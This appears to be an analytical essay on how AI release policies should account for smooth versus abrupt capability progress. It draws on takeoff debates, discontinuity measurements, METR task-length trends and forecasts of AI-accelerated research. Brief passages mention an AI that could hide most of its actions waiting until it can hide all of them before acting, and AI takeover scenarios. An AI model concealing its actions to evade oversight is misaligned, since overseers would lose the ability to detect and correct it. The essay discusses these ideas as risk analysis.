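# AI deployment policies under smooth and abrupt progress

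## What smooth and abrupt progress mean for releasing AI models

AI deployment policies are the rules by which companies and governments decide how to test a new AI model, where it may run and who may use it. Most of these rules depend on a guess about how much more capable the new model will be than the last one, because developers have to write them before they know. If the improvement is small, experience with the old model is a good guide, because the tests still measure the right things and the safeguards probably still work. If the improvement is large, the old tests and safeguards can both fail at once, and people might not notice until the model is in use.

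A company that has just trained its strongest model yet has to choose which tests to run and for how long, whether its own staff may use the model in the meantime, whether the model may access the internet, and which customers get it first. Tests alone may not settle these choices. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from that summer in which the company had allowed limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, and the model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions.

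A company still faces the decision if it keeps a model internal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, says that the risks of developing and testing a model internally grow with the model's capabilities.

### Basic terms

A *model* is a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs, such as a question or a piece of code, into outputs. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts; anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an *evaluation* as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential effects, before or after it goes into use. *Release* means making the trained model available to other people, either as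 an online service, with the weights staying on the company's computers, or as a file of weights to download. *Containment* means the technical and physical limits on what a model can reach and on who can take its weights, such as cutting off its internet access or locking the data centre.

Researchers disagree about how to define *internal deployment*. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, so it ends when the first customer gets access. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves out models that customers can use but that the company also uses for its most sensitive work, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. They define the term by the work the model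 does instead. They seem to be right for risks inside the company, since releasing a model doesn't change that work. For questions about release, the narrower sense is more useful, which is use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release.

### Fast progress and sudden progress

The usual vocabulary for AI progress conflates how fast AI advances with how evenly it advances. Much of that vocabulary concerns *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: minutes to days is fast, months or years is moderate, and decades or centuries is slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead used economic growth, defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. *Distinguishing definitions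 of takeoff*, a 2020 blog post, lists these and roughly ten other definitions. A takeoff lasting a few years could be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

In practice, "slow takeoff" came to mean a smooth one. Another post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, objects to the term because a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one. If AI improves evenly, each generation is already good enough to help build the next, so the research speeds up early. If the decisive abilities arrive all at once, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. The post only weakly expects the smooth takeoff to be faster. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reaches the same conclusion, provided that the research is equally hard in both worlds, which nobody can check.

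Progress has been both fast and smooth before. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of generative adversarial networks, an early method for making images. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photographic. Over those four years, each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power, with no single project leaping ahead.

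*More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* separates seeing a dangerous system coming from having time to respond to it. A sudden break in the trend might warn people, though possibly too late to be of use, while slow, smooth progress might never warn them because they get used to each change as it comes. Time to respond depends mostly on how fast progress is in calendar time, but if progress is smooth, people facing a dangerous system would already have AI almost as strong to help them. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, treats continuity as a measure of "surprise", which is close to what a company writing a release policy needs to know.

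*Smooth progress* means that each new model lands close to the past trend, and *abrupt progress*, or a *jump*, means that a new model lands far above it. None of the labels is perfect, since a continuous curve can be extremely steep and some have objected that "smooth" sounds reassuring.

### Measuring a jump

The standard measure of abruptness comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden advances across the history of technology. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from past trends. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For instance, computer chess had a discontinuity in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress.

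AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* adds a correction for the time that passed anyway:

size of the jump = time the old trend would have needed − time that actually passed

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

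The same calculation works for AI models, given something to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, proposes one possible measure of the length of task a model can finish: the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A "2-hour model" succeeds about half the time on work that takes a person two hours. The figure does not measure how long the model itself takes. Three invented cases, with round numbers, show that the speed of progress does not determine how even it is.

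| Case | Earlier trend | Task length reached | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEADY | doubling every 4 months | 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours at months 0, 4, 8 and 12 | none |
| JUMP | doubling every 4 months | 1, 2 and 16 hours at months 0, 4 and 8 | 8 months |
| FAST BUT EVEN | doubling every month | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours at months 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | none |

In JUMP, everyone expects a 4-hour model at month 8 and gets a 16-hour one. Going from 2 hours to 16 takes three doublings, which is twelve months of progress at the old rate. It arrived in four, so the model is eight months early. (Equivalently, it is two doublings above the trend, and the trend would have reached 16 hours at month 16.)

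AI Impacts would not have recorded this eight-month jump, since it reported only jumps of ten years or more. That threshold makes sense for a history of ships and explosives, but for a company about to release a model, the relevant comparison is how long it needs to prepare new tests and safeguards. If that takes half a year, an eight-month jump is large.

FAST BUT EVEN has no jump, but capability grows sixteenfold over four months, compared with eightfold in the last four months of JUMP. The company in FAST BUT EVEN has a correct forecast and a series of intermediate models. It can try its safeguards on the 4-hour model and then the 8-hour model before it meets the 16-hour one, though it gets only a month with each. In JUMP, the company has four months with the 2-hour model, but its forecast is wrong and it has no intermediate models to practise on.

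The measured size of a jump always depends partly on the trend chosen, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgement to choose one. JUMP has only two models before the surprise, and two points fit a straight line as well as they fit a doubling curve. On a straight line, capability grows by one hour every four months. The extra 14 hours then represent 56 months of progress, and the jump is 52 months instead of eight. AI Impacts leans towards exponential curves in ambiguous cases, which is sensible for AI.

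A change of pace raises a similar difficulty, because progress in the FAST BUT EVEN world is smooth only for people who already know they are in it. If the STEADY world switches at month 4 to doubling every month, the 4-hour model arrives at month 5 and the 8-hour model at month 6. Each is three months earlier than the old rate would predict from the previous model. AI Impacts accepts a new, faster trend after two surprises in a row, so the 16-hour model at month 7 counts as expected.

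### Where a jump can appear

Progress can jump on one measure without jumping on another. AI Impacts lists many ways to measure even a machine as simple as the cotton gin, including cotton ginned per minute in a laboratory, cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning and the number of injured workers. For AI models, a jump can appear in an underlying measure, in one specific ability, or only in what the public sees.

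Task length is an underlying measure, and so is a score on a standard test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such measure gives AI capability a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Scores can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, so a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The objection also applies to the three cases, because three doublings in task length need not be three equal gains in anything else. Measuring a jump in months avoids part of the problem, because it only requires estimating when the old trend would have reached the same score, but it does not show whether the score rises with the danger.

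A specific ability can leap while the underlying measure barely moves. Suppose breaking into a computer network takes 100 steps, a single mistake ends the attempt, and the steps succeed or fail independently. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 37%. The success rate per step has risen modestly, but the threat to the network's owner has gone from negligible to serious. Lewis notes that for some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero is transformative. Companies do report leaps of this kind. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which disclosed a significant leap in cyber capabilities in its Mythos model before releasing it.

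Finally, a company that holds models back can make smooth progress look like a jump to the public. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The current gap may be wider. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt the strongest can ever be released safely. These are insiders' accounts, and they don't include an estimate of the gap in months.

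*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and only 20% expected public release. The group is small, and participants also named sales revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting as pressures toward release. One participant described a middle course, in which a company keeps its best model and sells cheaper ones trained to imitate it.

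That middle course can produce a jump even when the underlying progress is even. Suppose a company's own models follow STEADY, but it sells weaker versions that reach 1 hour at month 0, 1.4 hours at month 4, and 2 hours at month 8. To outsiders, capability is doubling every eight months. At month 12 the company releases its full 8-hour model. That model is on the company's internal trend, but outsiders see sixteen months of progress, at the earlier rate, in four months. This is a jump of twelve months, larger than the one in JUMP.

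If the company had released nothing between months 0 and 12, and outsiders had kept expecting a doubling every four months, the 8-hour model would have been on trend for them too. AI Impacts does not count a long standstill followed by a catch-up as a discontinuity. But customers would still have gone from a 1-hour model to an 8-hour one overnight. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report test scores for their internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Under that policy, outsiders would have known about the 4-hour model in month 8, though without having used it.

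## Why people expect smooth progress or sudden jumps

The best-known arguments on both sides come from a long exchange between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that AI would transform the economy before any AI far beyond human level existed. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript in which Yudkowsky answers that essay section by section and the two then argue directly. Christiano still gave about a one-in-three chance to the sudden takeoff he was arguing against, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

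### The case for smooth progress

Christiano assumes that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before the thing itself, so he expects an AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before one that is superb at it. Yudkowsky accepts that such precursors exist but doubts that they help, because they may come too late to serve as a warning. The physicists who built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, for example, had one that was almost self-sustaining only an hour earlier.

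The argument must therefore also assume that the slightly worse version already has a large effect on the world. Yudkowsky thinks this is often false. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency that used 95% of its ideas and carried 10% of its transactions. Laws and slow institutions may also keep imperfect AI out of the economy until much stronger AI exists. A small gain in ability can also completely change how an AI behaves. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide all of it before acting.

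Christiano's remaining premise is that competitors will build profitable intermediate systems before anyone builds a much more powerful one. If it is worth spending some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited by spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform it. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that suddenly overtook earlier Go programs and beat the best human players. Christiano replies that hardly anyone had spent much on computer Go, so a large team could easily leap ahead of lone programmers. He expected far fewer such surprises once companies were investing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in AI.

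Companies now invest on that scale, so this premise is the easiest to check. A large jump in an ability would be strong evidence against Christiano's view if several rich companies were already competing to improve it, but not if the ability had been neglected. However, the premise is about what companies build, and the public may never see the intermediate models they keep internal.

Christiano's economic forecast is harder to use as a test. He expects world output to double over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. A jump from today's growth of a few per cent straight to a one-year doubling would prove him wrong. But Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until AI ends the world, so on his view any refutation would come too late to act on.

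### The case for jumps

Yudkowsky's most general argument is that a trend looks smooth only after someone has found the right thing to measure. One example in the debate was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its score on a standard measure of how well a model predicts the next word was close to the earlier trend. But it could do many things its predecessors could not, and nobody had been able to say in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

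Christiano responded by asking for a better measure. He offered to forecast AI revenue, the jobs AI would do, or scores on any existing test, and doubted that an effect was real if it would show up in none of them. This is a fair challenge, and Yudkowsky did not propose an alternative. Still, a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know when a dangerous ability will appear. If forecasters can repeatedly predict those dates from smooth measures, Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker. But smooth measures are of little use to the company if they stay on trend while the abilities arrive far from the predicted dates.

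Yudkowsky also points to human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzee to human. Chimpanzees are only somewhat cleverer than rhesus monkeys, but humans can build nuclear power stations. He concludes that for some possible mind designs, a small change brings many abilities at once.

Christiano objects that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, not for ability in science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could lie unused for millions of years. AI companies, by contrast, are always looking for usefulness and should find easy improvements early. Yudkowsky replies that this explains why evolution took so long to find the leap, but the leap is still there to be found. Astral Codex Ten judged that the analogy deserved little weight, which seems right. Language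 models have also spent several years being broadly useful but still below human level, which counts against a sharp gap.

Even without the evolutionary analogy, a missing ingredient could produce a jump. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas may be less than 95% as capable as one with all 20, and adding the last idea may improve many abilities at once. Christiano objects that if general reasoning is so valuable, developers will add it to their systems as soon as they can, even in a slow and expensive form, so it will first appear in a system too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but notes that a company could immediately give the weak system 100 times as many chips. His reply is strong if the idea comes from a small experiment, but weaker if the company is already using most of the chips it can get when it finds the idea.

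An observer could test for missing ingredients by comparing models trained with the same amount of computing power before and after a new method is introduced. If a single method sharply raised scores on many unrelated tests, that would support Yudkowsky's view. Years of progress from many small improvements would be evidence against it, but not conclusive evidence, because a missing ingredient could still be discovered later.

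The two had trouble finding predictions on which they differed, because both expected fairly steady progress until near the end. They eventually bet on when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, though their odds differed only slightly. Christiano also predicted that poor coding assistants would give way to slightly better ones, and that these would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. This prediction has held up well. But someone who believes in smooth progress can still expect very little time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months.

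### How AI speeds up AI research

People who expect sudden jumps point to a feedback loop in AI research. AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Better models speed up this research, which then produces further improvements sooner.

In the debate, Christiano imagined AI that doubles the speed of all AI research, doubles it again six months later, and then again after three months. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the times add up as follows:

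6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

| Speed of research, compared with no AI | Month reached |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0 |
| 4 times | 6 |
| 8 times | 9 |
| 16 times | 10.5 |
| 32 times | 11.25 |
| 64 times | about 11.6 |

This series skips no steps. Someone who assumed that each doubling would take as long as the last would be wrong by three months, then six weeks, then about three weeks, so their errors would shrink. But while a one-month safety test fits easily between the first two rows of the table, one that begins at month 11 is still running when research passes 64 times its original speed.

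Real progress would hit some limit before month 12. Even before that, improvements usually get harder to find, which works against the loop:

time for the next step = time for the last step × (increase in difficulty ÷ increase in research speed)

In the table, research speed doubles at each step and the difficulty stays the same. If difficulty also doubled, every step would take six months. If it tripled, the steps would take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and progress would slow even though AI was doing more of the work. It would count against a runaway loop if equal improvements kept taking as long as before, or longer, while AI's share of the research rose.

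Yudkowsky thinks AI progress could jump once AI systems help build better ones. He compares this loop to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons releases the next. If 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and if they lead to 1,001, it keeps growing. A tiny improvement in AI might likewise be enough to make self-improvement keep growing instead of dying out.

Progress can still be gradual after crossing that line. If the first step takes six months and each later step takes 99% as long as the one before, all the steps together take fifty years. A reactor can run away quickly because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. For AI research to run away that quickly, the steps would have to be very short already, or the loop would have to go from weak to very strong almost at once.

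### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, presented an economist-style version of this loop in his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He gave about a 10% chance of less than three months, 25% of less than a year, 50% of less than three years, and 80% of less than ten years.

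The model ranked AI systems by *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson guessed that going from 20% to 100% would need between ten and a billion times more effective compute, with ten thousand times near the middle. The model then simulated how investment, better chips and AI's own research would supply it.

Astral Codex Ten quotes a calculation that gives a reason to expect the last part of AI progress to go fast. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose that by the time AI matches human researchers, a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A company that could train such an AI could also run about 100 million copies of it, which would complete a doubling in 0.04 years, or about two weeks. The original rounds this up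 to a month. The calculation assumes that the copies wouldn't get in each other's way or run out of chips for experiments.

These odds are now mostly of historical interest. In the median run, investors recognized AI's potential around 2034 and human-level AI arrived in about 2043. Forecasters today can start from estimates of how much AI is already speeding up research. The AI Futures Model is the most prominent model that does this.

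### The AI Futures Model and its November forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, divides the path into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI acquires research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. In the third, AI does the research and the loop runs largely without people.

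To estimate the timing of the first stage, the group estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It originally used METR's measurements of task length, but nobody knows what task length would be enough, so it now prefers to use how much AI speeds up programmers. It estimates how long the part of the speed-up above 1 takes to double. Successive doublings would take a programmer from 1.5 times the normal speed to 2, 3 and then 5 times. The model feeds the effects of automation back into the pace of research, and the group runs it many times with different assumptions to get a range of dates.

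In November the group sharply revised those dates after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

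All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group used several methods to arrive at the 2027 date. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. The group also filtered the simulated runs from its existing model, keeping only those that matched the 1.7-fold estimate. In the median remaining run, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027.

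That last result deserves the most caution. If a model gave less than a 4% chance to what happened, an unlikely combination of its assumptions may be true, or the model may be built wrongly. Keeping the runs that fit addresses only the first possibility, and the group has not worked out why its model was wrong. It has at least made forecasts that could soon prove wrong. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and nobody has deliberately slowed down, that will count against them.

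The group's view of the pace also swung within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure the group later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario.

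### Could something hold the loop back?

METR's estimate of a doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

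If the doubling is real and due to AI, researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from growth in computing power, which did not speed up, so better methods have to make up the difference. If better methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now come three times as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

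Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes both parts of this calculation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in the computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also distrusts the polls. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its best AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. He estimates this to mean that AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast.

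This objection is serious, because people judge their own productivity poorly and a question about trade-offs is harder to answer carelessly. METR did see evidence for AI's role, but outsiders cannot check it. Figures for Anthropic's experiment compute over the past two years would largely settle the matter. If that compute stayed on trend, Tadepalli's explanation fails.

Whatever the speed-up is today, a shortage of computing power could stop it from growing. Davidson's 2023 model expressed this as a single number, ρ, in a standard economic formula. With labour and computing power given equal weight, it reads:

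research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ is, the more the scarcer input holds everything back. Davidson used −0.5. Cotra's calculation corresponds to ρ = 0, where output is the square root of labour times compute. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, the two values give these results:

| Increase in labour | Output at ρ = 0 | Output at ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
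| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 3.8 times |
| without limit | no limit | at most 4 times |

At ten times the labour, the results are too close for METR's wide range to tell them apart. They diverge only later, when the difference matters most. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly reads the evidence as counting against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without more chips, but leaving open whether chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR foresaw no serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific ones. If AI keeps taking over more of the research but the pace levels off until new data centres open, then chips are a real bottleneck.

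Even a cap would leave little time. If overall progress became four times as fast, the doubling time would fall from four months to one, and the STEADY case would become FAST BUT EVEN.

A shortage of data could also slow AI's progress in fields other than AI research. An AI company produces plenty of data about AI research, but may have much less about medicine, law or running a factory. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research, and do not show that an AI with superhuman skill at AI research would soon surpass experts in everything else. Mowshowitz expects that it would, because a company could use it to build a more general AI. If an AI kept improving at AI research for a year but did not improve at anything else, that would be good evidence that a lack of data limits progress in other fields.

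### What this leaves open for policy

People choosing a policy today do not know whether they will get intermediate models to learn from, or how long they will have with each one. Christiano's arguments are mainly relevant to the first question, and the feedback loop is mainly relevant to the second.

Outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of progress they are seeing. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. With the internal models included, the same period looks like a general acceleration. A regulator who saw only the public models might prepare for rare jumps when progress was speeding up throughout.

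It is also unsafe to build everything around the latest forecast, given how far forecasts moved in 2026. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes that superintelligence cannot arrive in 2027 or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. Astral Codex Ten advised preparing for both smooth and sudden progress, and worrying about which is more likely only where preparing for one comes at the expense of the other. This conflict occurs when a company assigns most of its safety staff to learning from each new model, because that work will be of little use if the next model skips the stages they were preparing for.

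## What past jumps in capability looked like

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last updated in 2020) is a historical survey of 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. To find cases, the researchers searched online, took suggestions and drew on what they already knew. They then looked for measures with enough historical data.

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred years. But many of these trends were too irregular for anyone to have known what to expect next. When AI Impacts counted only clear breaks, it found ten events that each produced a jump of more than a century.

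Nuclear weapons are the most famous of the ten jumps. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic, because all earlier messages had gone by ship and taken over a week.

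Both jumps are narrower than they sound. The transatlantic telegraph cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts also found no clear sign that nuclear weapons gave more explosive power for the money.

AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the survey doesn't measure how common jumps are. About a third of the trends had a clear jump of a century or more, which AI Impacts treats as a loose upper bound on the share for technology in general. Only 1.4% of new data points in these trends were such jumps. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and error rates in image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more, though much smaller jumps would matter to an AI company.

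The causes of the jumps are more relevant to AI than their frequency. Aeroplanes became steadily faster from 1903, but ships kept the record for crossing the Atlantic because no plane could fly that far. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record jumped even though planes had improved gradually for sixteen years. Intercontinental missiles caused another jump in 1957, and Grace thinks that someone following the trend in rocket speeds could have forecast it. A ballistic missile has to reach a certain speed to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to be much faster than any plane.

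### Emergent abilities

Language models seemed to jump in a similar way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, simple arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every sum wrong, and making them several times larger barely helped. Scores rose steeply only beyond a certain size.

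Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of these jumps. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests came from just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the sudden rise became a steady improvement.

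As in the 100-step attack on a computer network, small gains on each step multiply. For a ten-step task:

success on the whole task = (success per step)^10

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 60% to 70% is a real improvement, but it barely changes how many multi-step tasks the model finishes. Raising it from 80% to 95% takes the model from failing nearly always to succeeding more often than not. Anyone who had recorded the results of individual steps could have predicted this jump.

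A better scoring method makes the jump less mysterious, but the network's owner still faces a sudden threat. In a LessWrong discussion of *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, one commenter saw some value in the paper but agreed with the essayist Gwern Branwen, who had argued that GPT-3's scores at predicting text had nothing to do with why the model mattered.

Later research partly supported both sides. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models of different sizes at equal skill in predicting text. On some tests the models did no better than guessing until that skill passed a particular level, even when the scoring gave partial credit, so scoring does not explain every case. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave weak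 models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when ordinary models would acquire it. In some cases the predictions held for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

### How evenly task length has grown

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The length of the tasks the best model could complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a trend METR (2026) called smooth.

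The pace has since picked up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Early in 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that task length was growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The slowdown has not happened yet. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, again found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

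Progress in task length has therefore become about twice as fast, but the speedup was spread over a couple of years and many models. It looks more like a move from STEADY towards FAST BUT EVEN than like JUMP.

One model might still have been a jump. Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about five hours, the longest METR had measured by January 2026. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after it, and METR estimated its task length at about 12 hours. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking that number literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The size of the jump depends on which figure is right and on which earlier pace one uses:

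| Task length of Opus 4.6 | Jump, if the trend was a doubling every 7 months | Jump, if the trend was a doubling every 135 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | none (2 months behind trend) | none (2 months behind trend) |
| 12 hours | 6 months | 3 months |
| 66 hours | 24 months | 14 months |

In the middle row, the increase from 5 hours to 12 is about 1.26 doublings, which would have taken nearly nine months at the old pace. It took two and a half months, so the model was about six months early. Given the other rows, a company could not have told from these measurements whether its new model was ordinary or two years ahead of schedule.

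Long tasks are expensive to time, and in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The trend is much more reliable than any single model's position on it. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make any one model's task length 2.3 times too high or too low.

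Doubling the length of tasks that AI can complete may also require a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks with a small gain in ability. The next tenfold increase, to five hours, took a much larger gain. An apparent jump in task length in the early years could therefore be due to the tasks used in the test rather than a large gain in ability.

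### Changes of pace in Epoch's index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index of general capability. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index has one clear break, in mid-to-late 2024, when it began rising about twice as fast. The first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared at that time. The index rose at a roughly steady rate both before and after the break.

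When each company is plotted separately, only OpenAI's models show faster progress in 2024. Because they were the best available at the time, they caused the break in the overall index. Anthropic's progress sped up a year later, in late 2025, also to about twice its earlier rate. An outsider following the overall index would not have expected this change.

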